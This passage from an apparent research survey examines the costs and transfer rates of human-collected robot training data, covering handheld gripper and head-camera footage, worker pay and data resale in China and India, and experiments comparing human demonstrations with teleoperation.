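A rate of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable working figure for post-training on these four tabletop tasks, using a stationary two-armed robot with the collector's gripper and cameras. It shouldn't be applied to a robot with a five-fingered hand or to tasks that depend on feeling force.

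### The gain from pretraining

Wei and colleagues also pretrained StarVLA-QwenPI on 4,000 hours of handheld data covering many tasks. After the same post-training as before, its success rate rose by 18.1 percentage points, from 51.3% to about 69%. On the remote control insertion task, the pretrained model did better with 800 demonstrations than the original with 3,200.

Recording those 2,400 extra demonstrations would take roughly 7.5 to 15 hours. If other tasks saved as much, the savings would match the 4,000 hours of pretraining data after about 270 to 530 tasks. For a company that wants a robot for one job, the recording time saved doesn't justify such pretraining, although the higher success rate might. A company building a general model can spread the cost over all its customers.

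The model's error in predicting movements also fell by 41% on ten tasks absent from pretraining. The error stayed highest for folding clothes, and cloth made up less than 1% of the pretraining footage. Yet shirt folding was among the tasks that improved most on the real robot. Prediction error is a poor substitute for robot trials, as *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* also found.

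### What a usable hour costs

Handheld grippers are cheap. Chi and colleagues put the parts for one gripper at 73 dollars and its camera and accessories at 298, so a pair costs 742 dollars. *AoE*, a paper on collecting video with smartphones, estimates 300 to 800 dollars per collector for devices of this type, compared with more than 50,000 for teleoperation with industrial arms.

Labour is cheap too, at least in China. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that companies recruit handheld collectors through social media, supply the equipment and pay them about 20 yuan (3 dollars) an hour or 200 yuan (30 dollars) a day. For an eight-hour day, the daily rate comes to 25 yuan an hour.

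The yield is harder to establish because HiFi-UMI's 96% is the share of recordings that pass the checks, which leaves out the time collectors spend resetting objects and moving between places. In the cup experiment, each demonstration took about 31 seconds of a person's time. If recording took 11 to 23 of those seconds, as in HiFi-UMI's tasks, and 96% of recordings passed, the yield was about 0.35 to 0.7.

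The estimate below also assumes that an 800-dollar device lasts 2,000 working hours. The processing cost of 30 yuan per usable hour is a guess, enough for about an hour of human checking and some computing.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per paid hour | 20 yuan ($3.00) | 25 yuan ($3.70) |
| Equipment per paid hour | 2.7 yuan ($0.40) | 2.7 yuan ($0.40) |
| Yield | 0.7 | 0.35 |
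| Pay and equipment per usable hour | 32 yuan ($4.80) | 79 yuan ($11.80) |
| Processing per usable hour | 30 yuan ($4.50) | 30 yuan ($4.50) |
| Producer's cost per usable hour | 62 yuan ($9) | 109 yuan ($16) |
| Producer's cost per useful hour, at a transfer rate of 0.3 | 210 yuan ($31) | 360 yuan ($54) |

Chinese buyers pay 100 to 300 yuan (15 to 45 dollars) an hour for robot-free data, which covers the cost per usable hour and leaves some room for management and profit. But the transfer rate comes from HiFi-UMI's six-camera rig, which may cost much more than 800 dollars. If the rig cost 8,000 dollars, a usable hour would cost about 97 to 178 yuan (14 to 27 dollars), and a useful hour 320 to 590 yuan (48 to 88 dollars).

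Teleoperation at AgiBot's busy station cost an estimated 740 to 890 yuan (110 to 133 dollars) per useful hour, or 263 to 317 yuan (39 to 47 dollars) if its clips lasted 30 seconds. The cheap gripper costs far less per useful hour than the higher estimate, but about the same as the lower one.

Most of the saving comes from not needing a robot. Wei and colleagues report that a usable teleoperated demonstration took several times as long to obtain as a handheld one, and each teleoperation session needed two people. If "several" means five, the 300 teleoperated demonstrations took as much labour as 3,000 handheld ones, which is close to the 3,200 they used. The two methods would then have reached the same success rate with about the same labour.

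Handheld capture therefore saves less where wages are high. At the American employment cost of 36 to 40 dollars an hour, a useful hour of handheld data costs about 170 to 390 dollars before processing, compared with 175 to 535 for teleoperation. For an American producer, the stronger reason to use grippers is that collectors can take them to new places.

Large producers don't necessarily make full use of that freedom. HiFi-UMI's 20,000 hours come from about 480 scenes, or about 42 hours per scene, compared with 28 at AgiBot. HiFi-UMI averages around 9,000 demonstrations per scene, so collectors would need to perform 180 different tasks in each scene to keep to 50 demonstrations per task.

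### Half a million hours at Generalist

Generalist, an American robotics company, has collected far more of this kind of data. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours in November 2025, from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. By April 2026, *GEN-1* reported a total of more than half a million. The increase is about 46,000 hours a month, or the equivalent of the whole of AgiBot World every two days. At the yields assumed above, collecting data at that rate would take roughly 400 to 800 people working full time.

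The pretraining data comes from people using low-cost wearable devices and includes no robot data. Generalist then adapts the model with about an hour of robot data per task. On three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones), GEN-1 averaged 99% success, compared with 64% for the earlier GEN-0 and 19% for a version of GEN-0 without pretraining. The rise from 19% to 64% is a better guide to what the handheld hours contributed than the rise to 99%, because GEN-1 also used new training methods, including learning from the robot's own experience. A transfer rate can't be calculated from these figures because there is no comparison with an equal amount of teleoperation data.

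Generalist has also varied the gripper itself. Its data includes about 9,000 variations of fingers and tools, according to *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands*, intended to expose the model to many kinds of contact. If this works, a buyer's robot might not need to match the collector's gripper as closely as HiFi-UMI's robot did.

By August 2026, Generalist could use a handheld recording as an instruction. In *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model receives one 3-to-12-second demonstration and attempts the task without further training. It averaged 59% success on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money from a wallet. Brief training on five minutes of data per task, about 50 demonstrations, raised the average to 83%. For simple tasks like these, nearly all the recording cost is now in pretraining.

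## Head-camera video: what workers are paid and buyers charged

A head camera leaves the wearer's hands free, so people can record while doing their ordinary jobs. At a Chinese garment factory that 易 describes, sewing workers earn an extra 10 yuan (1.50 dollars) for each hour they wear one. Robot companies pay 100 to 300 yuan (15 to 45 dollars) for an hour of data collected without a robot, which includes such video. The footage passes through several companies after it is recorded, and some of it never reaches the buyer.

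### What the wearer earns

Workers receive the 10 yuan on top of their wage. The factory already pays them for the sewing, so the data company has to compensate them only for the nuisance of wearing the device. It may also have to pay the factory. Carson Lin, a data supplier in Dongguan, told Rest of World that some factory owners hesitate because they expect the equipment to slow their workers down. Lin pays for the data and tells the owners that the trained robots will one day work in their factories.

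People who film at home don't also earn a wage from an employer for that time. Gao Bo, a stay-at-home mother in Shandong, told Rest of World that she records her chores six hours a day for 20 yuan (3 dollars) an hour.

Mifeng, the data company that AgiBot spun off, starts at the same rate on its gig platform but pays only for accepted hours. Collectors get 20 yuan per accepted hour plus a bonus of 0, 20, 23 or 25 yuan an hour, depending on how many accepted hours they record that day. The 45 yuan (6.70 dollars) that Mifeng's staff advertised before the launch is therefore the highest hourly rate.

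Collectors also rent the camera. When 易 tried the platform in October 2026, the promotional rent was 19 yuan (2.80 dollars) a day with a one-week minimum, and the normal rent was about 39 yuan (5.80 dollars). At the promotional price, a beginner on the base rate needs nearly seven accepted hours to cover the first week's rent. 易 filmed about 30 minutes of wiping tables and similar chores. The platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan (1.50 dollars), about half of one day's promotional rent. Someone with six accepted hours a day would keep 14 to 42 yuan (2 to 6.20 dollars) per hour after rent, depending on the bonus and the rental price.

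The garment workers, by contrast, earn their bonus for every hour they wear the camera. If half the footage is usable, the 10-yuan bonus comes to 20 yuan per usable hour, the same as Mifeng's base rate.

### Pay outside China

Indian workers earn similar amounts. A woman in Chennai who films herself cooking gets 250 rupees, just over 2 dollars, per hour of video, according to *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026), an AFP report in Dawn. She sends her recordings to Objectways, a data company that also has cameras on workers in a textile factory in Karur and runs studios furnished as homes. One studio worker records about 90 four-minute clips a day, or six hours of video. For an eight-hour shift, that would be a yield of 0.75 hours of video per hour worked, before quality checks. Objectways changes the studio wallpaper only after several thousand hours of filming, so much of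 that video must show nearly the same scene.

*Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (Kava, 2026) reports that the American staffing company Instawork offered stallholders 300 rupees an hour, then cut the rate within days to 200, roughly 2 dollars. Some had heard that it was now 100. The stallholders had only a spoken agreement, and one who had worn the camera for five days had been paid for two. Instawork told Kava that contributors review the rate before accepting work and can have their footage deleted, but none of the workers Kava interviewed knew about the deletion process. Instawork also hires people to perform scripted kitchen tasks in rented flats for 25,000 rupees a month, or about 125 rupees an hour for a 200-hour month.

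Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, recruits contributors worldwide through an app called Index. Figure's *Introducing Index* doesn't give an hourly rate, but its totals imply a rough minimum of 2.90 dollars per hour of video. Figure had paid contributors 15 million dollars in four months, and they were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day. At that pace, they would have uploaded about 5.2 million hours over the four months. Uploads presumably started much lower, so the average pay per hour of video was higher.

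Entrepreneur earlier reported pay of up to 50 dollars an hour for filming chores. Some specialised work may still pay that well, but a company that needs video of ordinary housework has little reason to pay that much when people elsewhere will film for 2 or 3 dollars an hour. American wages therefore matter much less here than in teleoperation. Contributors may need only a phone and a headband, and Rest of World reports that American companies have already moved much of this work to poorer countries.

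### Recorded, accepted and approved hours

A platform rejects footage when something blocks the lens, a movement is sloppy or a task is unfinished. To catch one common fault during filming, Objectways' app sounds an alarm when it can't detect the wearer's hands.

Acceptance rates vary widely. 易 got at least two-thirds of the test footage accepted. In 雷峰网's *对话 EgoScale 创始人*, the founder of EgoScale claims that 80% of the company's recording is usable, compared with 50% or even 10% at many competitors. EgoScale, a Chinese data company unconnected with the NVIDIA research project of the same name, tells new collectors how much money they will lose by filming from the wrong angle and sends them feedback the same day they record. The founder was promoting the company, but the range is plausible because Yuan and colleagues also kept only a tenth of their raw video.

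The customer may then reject footage that the platform has already paid for, because it lacks the movement information the customer needs or shows the wrong task. Robot makers interviewed for Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) complained that suppliers' data was inconsistent in quality.

These late rejections cost the producer the most. Suppose that collectors record 100 hours and a platform accepts 80, paying the collectors 20 yuan for each accepted hour and nothing for the other 20 hours. The platform then spends 50 yuan processing each accepted hour. If the customer approves only 60, the platform bears the loss on the 20 that the customer rejects. It has spent 5,600 yuan (835 dollars) in total, which is 93 yuan (14 dollars) per approved hour, compared with 70 yuan (10 dollars) per accepted hour.

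### What a data company adds before sale

Before anyone records, intermediaries find factories and homes, recruit people through labour agencies and hand out cameras. 易 reports that an order may pass through several layers of subcontractors before it reaches the person wearing the camera. Each layer presumably takes a share of the payment.

EgoScale uses two cameras on a cap and uploads the video wirelessly the same day. Its founder argues that six cameras would produce too much data for this, and that companies using memory cards have to manage their collectors in person. Maxinsights, an American supplier, made a similar saving by cutting its cameras from six to four. But when it started out with GoPros, the wearer's hands kept leaving the picture, so a cheaper set-up can also reduce the amount of usable footage.

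Next, the company removes unusable and private material. The Korean company Crowdworks conceals people's identities and discards bad footage, then has AI label the rest before specialists check and correct the labels (조, 2026, *피지컬 AI 학습비 낮출 '1인칭 영상' 가공 경쟁 본격화*). Figure's software discards any segment too similar to video it has already accepted, and the company also has analysts look for contributors who are trying to get round its automatic filters.

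Twelve Labs, another company in 조's report, says customers want video cut into separate actions and labelled with detailed descriptions of how hands and objects interact over time. Some customers also need the position of each hand in three dimensions. Rick Zhuang of NVIDIA told Shao (2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*) that recognising an activity is different from understanding exactly how a hand grips a tool. He considers human review essential where objects hide part of the hand or it is unclear when one action ends and the next begins.

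EgoScale's finished package contains synchronised video from both cameras, motion-sensor readings, camera calibration, task descriptions, action boundaries, hand positions and quality scores. A company that sells only the original video can skip most of the work this requires, so two sellers' prices per hour may be for very different products.

### Why the reported costs and prices disagree

An unnamed industry expert told the newsletter ChinaTalk that capturing an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan (15 dollars) and preparing it for robot training costs another 500 to 700 yuan (75 to 104 dollars), according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026). The total of 600 to 800 yuan is at least twice the highest price that 易 found for robot-free data, so suppliers would lose money on every hour if both figures described the same product.

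易's price and the expert's costs are probably for different products. 易's price covers a broad category of portable data, from gripper recordings to head-camera video. EconoTimes presents the expert's costs as those of footage made to one customer's specification, though it doesn't list what the preparation includes. A supplier who pays collectors 20 to 45 yuan per accepted hour and sells it for 100 to 300 has 55 to 280 yuan (8 to 42 dollars) left for everything else, which isn't enough to cover the preparation included in the expert's costs.

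At the 21 to 26 yuan an hour that teleoperators earn, the expert's figure of 500 to 700 yuan also implies about 19 to 33 hours of manual work for each hour of video. Careful correction of hand positions frame by frame could take that long. But EgoScale has about 800 people labelling and 1,500 collectors passing through each month. If both groups worked similar hours, there would be about half an hour of labelling for each hour of collecting. The labellers may well work longer hours than the collectors, but not 40 times as long, as even the 19-hour estimate would require, so 500 yuan must be far too high for a supplier with good automation.

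Raw footage is cheaper still. 凤凰网科技's *机器人训练数据被曝反复转卖，来源不明数据低至每小时3元* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the magazine Caijing, quotes a data supplier's actual sale prices for ordinary single-camera video and for footage of unclear origin.

| Product | Per hour | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Footage of unclear origin | 3–5 yuan ($0.45–0.75) | Buyer's price |
| Ordinary raw video, one camera | 15–20 yuan ($2.20–3.00) | Buyer's price |
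| Robot-free data in general | 100–300 yuan ($15–45) | Buyer's price |
| Footage captured and prepared for training | 600–800 yuan ($89–119) | Producer's cost |

A price of 15 to 20 yuan for raw video barely covers the collector's pay, let alone recruiting and equipment. A price of 3 to 5 yuan can't cover the pay, and the supplier said most prices that low don't come from properly organised collection.

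American buyers may pay more than 易's range. In 钛媒体's *对话Maxinsights*, the company's founder forecasts revenue of about 250 million dollars for 2026. Maxinsights would have to charge an average of about 125 dollars (840 yuan) an hour to earn that by selling its existing stock of nearly two million hours once. The average would be about 46 dollars (310 yuan) if it instead sold a full year's output at its maximum capacity of 450,000 hours a month. Both estimates are rough and rely on an interested party's forecast, and selling the same hour to several customers would lower the price each one paid. Still, Maxinsights sells labelled, human-checked data with hand tracking, and even the lower estimate is just above the top Chinese price.

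The working estimate for ordinary processed video is therefore 100 to 300 yuan an hour. A buyer who wants accurate hand movements and a particular set of tasks can expect to pay several times as much. That would be close to the price of teleoperation data, though a robot may learn less from the video.

### Tailored footage and secret copies

A supplier could recover high preparation costs by selling the same hour to several buyers. An hour that costs 700 yuan (104 dollars) to produce breaks even with one buyer at 700 yuan or five at 140 yuan (21 dollars) each. But ChinaTalk reported that customers may specify the lighting, background and movements, and that exclusive contracts can prevent the supplier from reselling the footage. Suppliers have little power to refuse such terms.

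Even without an exclusive contract, the next customer may need different data. EgoScale's founder says orders differ on about 30 points, including the file format, the shape of the picture and the resolution. Customers also change their requirements after delivery as their models develop. EgoScale begins each new project by checking how much existing data it can reuse, which suggests that at least some of its contracts allow resale.

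Exclusivity is hard to enforce further down the supply chain. Caijing found teams strapping two phones together with a rubber band, one recording for the customer and the other making a copy to sell. Others put a GoPro next to the customer's device. Labour agencies can get much the same result by sending the same people back to the same place to film for another client. EgoScale's founder says one large customer looked at samples from 40 or 50 suppliers and found that several were identical.

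An honest supplier may therefore obey a contract that its subcontractors ignore, and have to compete with cheap copies of its own footage. Some robot makers now compare new footage with footage they already own before buying. This catches copies, but a new recording of the same person in the same kitchen may pass this check even though the robot would learn very little from it.

### Free footage

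Paxton (2026) reports in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* that Lightwheel, a robot-data company, has released 100,000 hours of head-camera video that anyone can download. The video ranges from cleaning to construction and shop work. Buying that much ordinary raw video would cost 1.5 to 2 million yuan (224,000 to 298,000 dollars), or 10 to 30 million yuan (1.5 to 4.5 million dollars) at the general price for data collected without a robot.

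For the largest buyers, this is a small amount of video. Figure's contributors upload 100,000 hours in less than two and a half days. The start-up Memories.ai told Shao that its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of testing its platform. One of Twelve Labs' American customers wants at least 7.3 million hours analysed each year.

The release probably adds to the downward pressure on prices, but it is unclear by how much. The available prices are for different products, each on a single date, and copying and oversupply would have lowered them anyway. *The view from Skeleton Coast* (von Csefalvay, 2026), written in early August, describes a market in which every seller offered the same commodity.

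Existing footage could well become almost free, because copying it costs almost nothing. New footage can't stay that cheap for long, because people won't keep filming for less than the work is worth to them. That now seems to be about 10 to 20 yuan an hour in China, before the company's other costs. To charge much more, a supplier needs to offer something the free collections lack. Memories.ai's customers ask for footage from a wider range of workplaces and from wrist cameras, which show exactly when a hand touches an object. 易 expects higher prices for complex tasks, rare settings and data that includes touch. Figure built its own collection system after suppliers failed to provide the volume, variety and quality it wanted.

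The more preparation free footage needs, the less it saves a buyer. For broad pretraining on video with few labels, it could save nearly the whole price. But if ChinaTalk's expert is right about the cost of preparation, capture accounts for only about 100 of the 600 to 800 yuan, so free raw video would save 13 to 17 percent.

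## Human demonstrations of the robot's own task, measured in person-hours

Most head-camera footage shows people doing their own jobs, and only some of it resembles what a particular robot has to do. A laboratory that wants to teach a robot one skill can instead record someone doing that task by hand, perhaps a hundred times, and train the robot on the recordings. Several teams have compared this with teleoperating the robot through the same task. They report the working time each method takes, which is easier to compare across countries than a price.

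### Counting people instead of money

A person-hour is one hour of one person's work, so two people who spend three hours driving a robot and resetting its table use six person-hours. *EgoLoAF* (Zeng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts the time spent on set-up, demonstrations, failed attempts and resets. If both kinds of work pay the same, a method that needs a third of the person-hours costs a third as much in labour, whatever the local wage.

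Person-hours measure only the labour in the cost formula. They leave out the cost of the robot, which makes teleoperation look cheaper than it is, and the cost of computing, which does the same for human video. Zeng and colleagues also exclude the time people spend annotating and reviewing recordings. An hour from a trained operator counts the same as an hour from someone with no training.

### RoboTryOn: success per person-hour

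*Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* presents RoboTryOn, a system that turns a video of human hands into a video of a robot doing the same thing. Software picks out a few frames where the hands slow down, and an image model replaces the person's arm with the robot's in each one. A video model then fills in the motion between these frames, following a skeleton of the person's hand. An inverse dynamics model compares frames one second apart and estimates the joint commands that would take the robot from one to the other. The video and commands together have the same form as a teleoperated episode.

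The team compared these synthetic episodes with teleoperation on four pick-and-place tasks, using a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. A person-hour produced 38 teleoperated episodes or 214 filmed ones. This gap is wider than the gap in recording time mentioned earlier (14 minutes against 45) because filmed episodes were shorter, at about 13 seconds against 22 for teleoperated ones. The team fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0.5 on various amounts of each and tested each version in 112 trials.

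| Training data per task | Person-hours for all four tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 teleoperated episodes | 1.05 | 18.8% |
| 30 teleoperated episodes | 3.16 | 34.8% |
| 50 teleoperated episodes | 5.26 | 47.3% |
| 10 human videos | 0.19 | 12.5% |
| 30 human videos | 0.56 | 25.0% |
| 50 human videos | 0.93 | 35.7% |
| 100 human videos | 1.87 | 51.8% |
| 15 of each | 1.86 | 35.7% |
| 25 of each | 3.10 | 50.0% |
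| 50 of each | 6.20 | 71.4% |

By interpolation, about 86 videos per task would match 50 teleoperated episodes, so each video was worth about 0.6 of an episode. The results for 30 and 50 videos give nearly the same figure. Because the videos are shorter than the episodes, an hour of video was worth about an hour of teleoperation data, a transfer rate of roughly 1. Recording the 86 videos would take 1.6 person-hours, compared with 5.3 for the 50 episodes, so a person-hour of filming was worth about 3.3 person-hours of teleoperation.

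These rates are approximate. With 112 trials per version, a video could plausibly be worth 0.4 to 0.9 of an episode. The team also reports that people moved only about 1.25 times as fast as the teleoperated robot, a smaller gap than the episode lengths imply. If the clips differed in length by only that much, the transfer rate would be about 0.75.

Each video helped more when the team mixed videos with teleoperation. Training on 25 videos and 25 teleoperated episodes did about as well as training on 50 teleoperated episodes, so each video replaced roughly one episode. That would be a transfer rate of about 1.75. But a laboratory with only two person-hours would still do better with video alone. Training on 100 videos per task gave 51.8% success, while 15 videos and 15 teleoperated episodes, which took the same time, gave 35.7%.

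### What RoboTryOn's person-hours leave out

Before RoboTryOn translated any video, the team trained its models on 3.79 hours of teleoperated recordings of this robot, including demonstrations of the same four tasks. At the rates above, those recordings took about 12 to 16 person-hours. Filming saves about 0.9 person-hours per task, so a laboratory would need to film 13 to 18 tasks to recover that time. A laboratory has to make the recordings only once per robot, and it can use teleoperated recordings it already has instead.

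Every video adds a computing cost. A 15-second demonstration takes about 695 seconds to process on an H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU, so an hour of demonstrations takes about 46 GPU-hours. If the GPU rents for 2 dollars an hour, that comes to about 93 dollars (620 yuan). Filming an hour of demonstrations takes a third of the person-hours needed for teleoperation, saving about three person-hours. The computing therefore costs more than the labour saved unless labour costs at least 31 dollars an hour, eight to ten times what AgiBot's operators earn. Filming could still be worthwhile in China because it also saves money on the robot.

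The system also needs footage from a fixed camera placed where the robot's head camera would be. The team reports that footage from a moving camera falls outside what the models learned, so the ordinary footage that data companies sell, filmed with cameras worn on people's heads, probably wouldn't work yet. The labels also can't capture force, so tight insertions remain difficult.

Human video had a clearer advantage on seven tasks for which the team had no robot demonstrations, such as pouring, brushing and opening an air fryer. Training on 50 videos per task, with no teleoperated episodes, gave average success rates of 48.5% on this robot and 40.3% on a second one. Adding teleoperated episodes of the four pick-and-place tasks raised those averages to 73.0% and 46.9%. Training on those teleoperated episodes alone gave 3.1% and 1.0%.

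Two older ways of processing the same videos, masking the human arm or drawing a robot over it, gave success rates below 10% on the new tasks, even with the teleoperated episodes. The action labels explain part of the difference. When the team replayed the labels in a simulator, RoboTryOn's completed the task in 69.7% of episodes, compared with 34.8% for labels made by mapping the human hand directly onto the robot's.

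### EgoLoAF: equal footage but unequal inputs

Zeng and colleagues tested human demonstrations on a walking humanoid, the Unitree G1. In the longest of their four tasks, the robot takes a tissue pack from a table, walks to a cabinet, half-squats to put the pack inside and closes both doors. People performed each task 150 times with an iPhone on their chest. The team also collected teleoperated demonstrations with the same total number of video frames, then trained a separate version of π0.5 on each set. Robots earned points for each completed step, up to 100.

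Human demonstrations scored 73.1 on average and teleoperation 74.4. However, the model trained on human data also received "affordances", which here means the position and orientation of each hand relative to the object. The team's ablation separates the effect of this extra input from the effect of the data:

| Training data | Without affordances | With affordances |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 53.2 | 73.1 |
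| Teleoperation | 74.4 | 86.3 |

With the same inputs, human data scored 21 points below teleoperated data when neither had affordances and 13 points below when both did. A laboratory could add affordances to teleoperated data without recording anything more, so the human data's 73.1 is more fairly compared with 86.3, the teleoperation score with affordances. The transfer rate was therefore below 1 for this robot and these tasks. The team didn't test smaller teleoperation sets, so we don't know how far below.

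Human collection took 2.9 person-hours for all four tasks, while teleoperation took 13.3. The paper's figure of 4.03 is the average of the four tasks' ratios. Teleoperation needed a second person, which accounts for a factor of two. In elapsed time, teleoperation took 1.2 to 1.6 times as long as human collection on three of the tasks and four times as long on the cabinet task. If a data factory managed with one operator per robot, the ratio of teleoperation labour to human collection labour would halve.

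### Why the speed advantage varies

Three other teams timed both methods. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPaint*, recorded people wearing sensor gloves in a room with 14 cameras, then used a simulator to re-render their movements as a robot's. Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *DUET*, had pairs of people demonstrate tasks for pairs of robots. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration*, built EgoHumanoid, the forerunner of EgoHumanoid-V2; both train walking robots. The table shows how many times as long teleoperation took.

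| Study | Smallest ratio | Largest ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 2.33 (tissue into box) | 8.00 (tissue into cabinet) | Person-hours for equal footage |
| Fan and colleagues | 2.57 (pick and place) | 5.33 (folding clothes) | Time for 100 successful demonstrations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 3.8 (passing a doll) | 8.1 (collecting trash) | Elapsed time per successful episode |
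| Shi and colleagues | 1.15 (loading a cart) | 2.4 (disposing of trash) | Time per episode |

Zhao and colleagues report an average ratio of 5.4. Both of their methods need two people, so the ratio in person-hours should be similar, or slightly higher because a third person sometimes helped reset the teleoperation scene. Shi and colleagues describe their advantage as about twofold, which is the average of the four tasks' ratios. The average time per episode fell less, from 62.1 to 39.7 seconds, a ratio of 1.6.

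In RoboPaint, the gap in collection time between teleoperation and demonstration by hand widened steadily as tasks became harder. A hundred demonstrations of folding clothes took about 16 hours by teleoperation and three by hand. Fan and colleagues attribute the widening gap to two-handed coordination and delicate force control, which people manage easily with their own hands.

Failures probably widen the gap, because the team counted only demonstrations without drops or resets. If an operator completes each step 90% of the time and a person working by hand 99%, the operator needs about 10% more attempts per successful demonstration on a one-step task. On a five-step task, the operator succeeds in 59% of attempts and the person in 95%, so the operator needs about 60% more.

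Zeng and colleagues found that returning the humanoid to its starting position after a long walk was also slow, which helps explain the ratio of 8 on the cabinet task.

A longer task doesn't always widen the gap between teleoperation and human demonstration. Loading a cart was the longest task in EgoHumanoid, yet teleoperation took only 15% longer than a human demonstration. Much of that task is pushing the cart, which a person perhaps can't do much faster than the robot. The advantage of human demonstration seems to grow mainly with the amount of fine handwork and how hard it is to reset the robot.

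### What each demonstration is worth

The speed of collecting demonstrations doesn't measure how much a robot learns from each one. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 on equal numbers of human and teleoperated demonstrations. With wrist cameras, the robot succeeded in 80% of trials after training on human demonstrations and 100% after teleoperation. Without wrist cameras, the rates were 46.6% and 83.3%. Each average covers only 30 trials. With wrist cameras, the robot pushed a block equally well after either kind of training, but its success rate at both picking up an object and pouring from a bottle was 100% after teleoperation and 70% after human demonstrations. A laboratory could use the time it saves to record more human demonstrations, but the team didn't test whether that would close the gap.

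DUET gives a lower limit on the transfer rate. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 60 human demonstrations, then on 30 teleoperated episodes. On all four tasks, this model did better than one trained on 50 teleoperated episodes. The 60 human demonstrations therefore replaced at least 20 teleoperated episodes, or at least a third of an episode each. Teleoperated episodes lasted 1.5 times as long as human demonstrations, so the transfer rate was at least 0.5. Total collection time fell by only 8 to 25%, because the 30 teleoperated episodes took up most of it.

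In EgoHumanoid, human demonstrations helped most in places where only people had recorded. Shi and colleagues combined 100 teleoperated episodes per task, all from a laboratory, with 300 human demonstrations from homes, shops and other places. Adding the human demonstrations raised the average score from 59% to 78% in the laboratory and from 31% to 82% in the other places. *Can Robots Learn from Watching Us?* (Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues, 2026) also reports that a few human demonstrations nearly doubled performance in unseen environments but slightly lowered it in familiar ones. Doriwala, Mannam and colleagues work for Scale, which has a commercial interest in the result.

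EgoHumanoid's robot learned where to walk from human data better than it learned how to grasp, so a single transfer rate for the whole task would hide the difference. In the new places, a model trained only on human demonstrations put a pillow on a bed in 95% of trials, while the laboratory-trained model never did. But when the robot had to pick a toy from a display beside its cart, it succeeded in 5% of trials with human data alone, 15% with teleoperation alone, and 60% with both.

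People can also work too fast for the robot. In RoboTryOn, slowing the synthetic videos to the pace of teleoperation raised success on the four pick-and-place tasks from 75.9% to 85.7%, while speeding them up to twice that pace lowered it to 57.1%. Software adjusts the speed after recording, so the collector can keep working at a natural pace.

### How much robot data the model has seen before

Almost all these teams began with a model that had already learned from many robots. Kareer and colleagues found that human video helped only broadly pretrained models. They added the same human demonstrations to models with different amounts of robot pretraining. The first was a vision-language model with no robot training. The others had learned from 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in the team's data for the target robots, and the last had also learned from many other kinds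 of robot.

Human demonstrations gave no benefit at 0 or 25%. The benefit was clear at 75 and 100%, and larger still when pretraining included other robots. On one task, tidying a dresser, human data may have made the less broadly pretrained models worse.

Broader pretraining also helped the robot learn from human videos. In an egg-packing task, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons, but only the human videos showed how to sort them by colour. As pretraining became more varied, sorting soon stopped improving without the videos but kept improving with them. The most broadly pretrained model sorted 78% of eggs correctly with the videos and 57% without. Kareer and colleagues also found that broader pretraining made the model represent human and robot recordings more similarly, which could explain why it learned from both. Physical Intelligence, the robotics company behind the study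 and π0.5, describes the overall gain as roughly a doubling on tasks with little robot data.

The team also compared human demonstrations with a similar amount of data from the target robot. The two worked nearly equally well for sorting eggs and tidying the dresser, which suggests a transfer rate close to 1. For clearing a table, human data gave a score of 25% and robot data 65%. Teleoperating a different model of robot arm for 7.45 hours also helped with that task, but less than data from the target robot did. So some of the loss comes from collecting data on a different body, even when that body is another robot.

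The choice of pretrained model also matters. Adding RoboTryOn's synthetic episodes to teleoperation raised success on the four pick-and-place tasks by 29 percentage points with π0.5 but by only 7 with RLDX-1.

The person-hours for RoboTryOn, EgoLoAF and EgoHumanoid therefore exclude the time spent collecting the robot data used to train π0.5. A company that uses an existing model doesn't have to collect that data again.

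Broad robot pretraining may not always be necessary for human demonstrations to help. DUET's model had none, but human demonstrations improved it once the team added teleoperation. *RoboPaint* also trained a smaller model without this pretraining. It reached 50% success when trained on human demonstrations alone, compared with 76.6% when trained on teleoperation. Its training images already showed a robot, so the model didn't have to learn how human hands correspond to robot ones. A laboratory without a broadly pretrained model might therefore do best to translate its human video into robot video, or to follow it with some teleoperation.

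## HumanScale: 5,000 hours of human video against 5,000 hours of robot data

Most of the models in those comparisons had already learned from many hours of robot data before training on human demonstrations. *HumanScale*, published in June 2026, tests whether human video can replace that earlier robot data. The team pretrained one copy of a model on human video and another on the same number of hours of robot recordings, then gave both the same robot training.

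The model is a world-action model with separate but linked networks for video and actions. The video network starts as Wan 2.2, an existing video generator, so even a version that skips pretraining has already learned a good deal about how scenes move.

The team selected 5,000 hours of first-person human footage with varied objects, skills and places from HumanNet, a million-hour collection of web video. The robot data pools recordings from several kinds of robot. Post-training used 15 tasks from AgiBot World with 100 demonstrations each, or roughly 12 to 25 hours in total if a demonstration lasts 30 to 60 seconds. The team then tested the models on new recordings of those 15 "seen" tasks, with unfamiliar objects, and on 25 "unseen" tasks absent from the post-training data.

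### Turning a hand into a gripper

Software converts the hand movements in web video into pseudo-action labels, which stand in for robot commands. It treats each hand as a robot gripper with a position, an orientation and a degree of opening.

The same group set out the steps in a follow-up from November, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*. Software first expresses the wrist's position relative to the camera, so that the action lines up with what the model sees. It then rotates the wrist's axes to a common convention, because each dataset defines them differently. Finally, it converts the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger into a gripper opening g:

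g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

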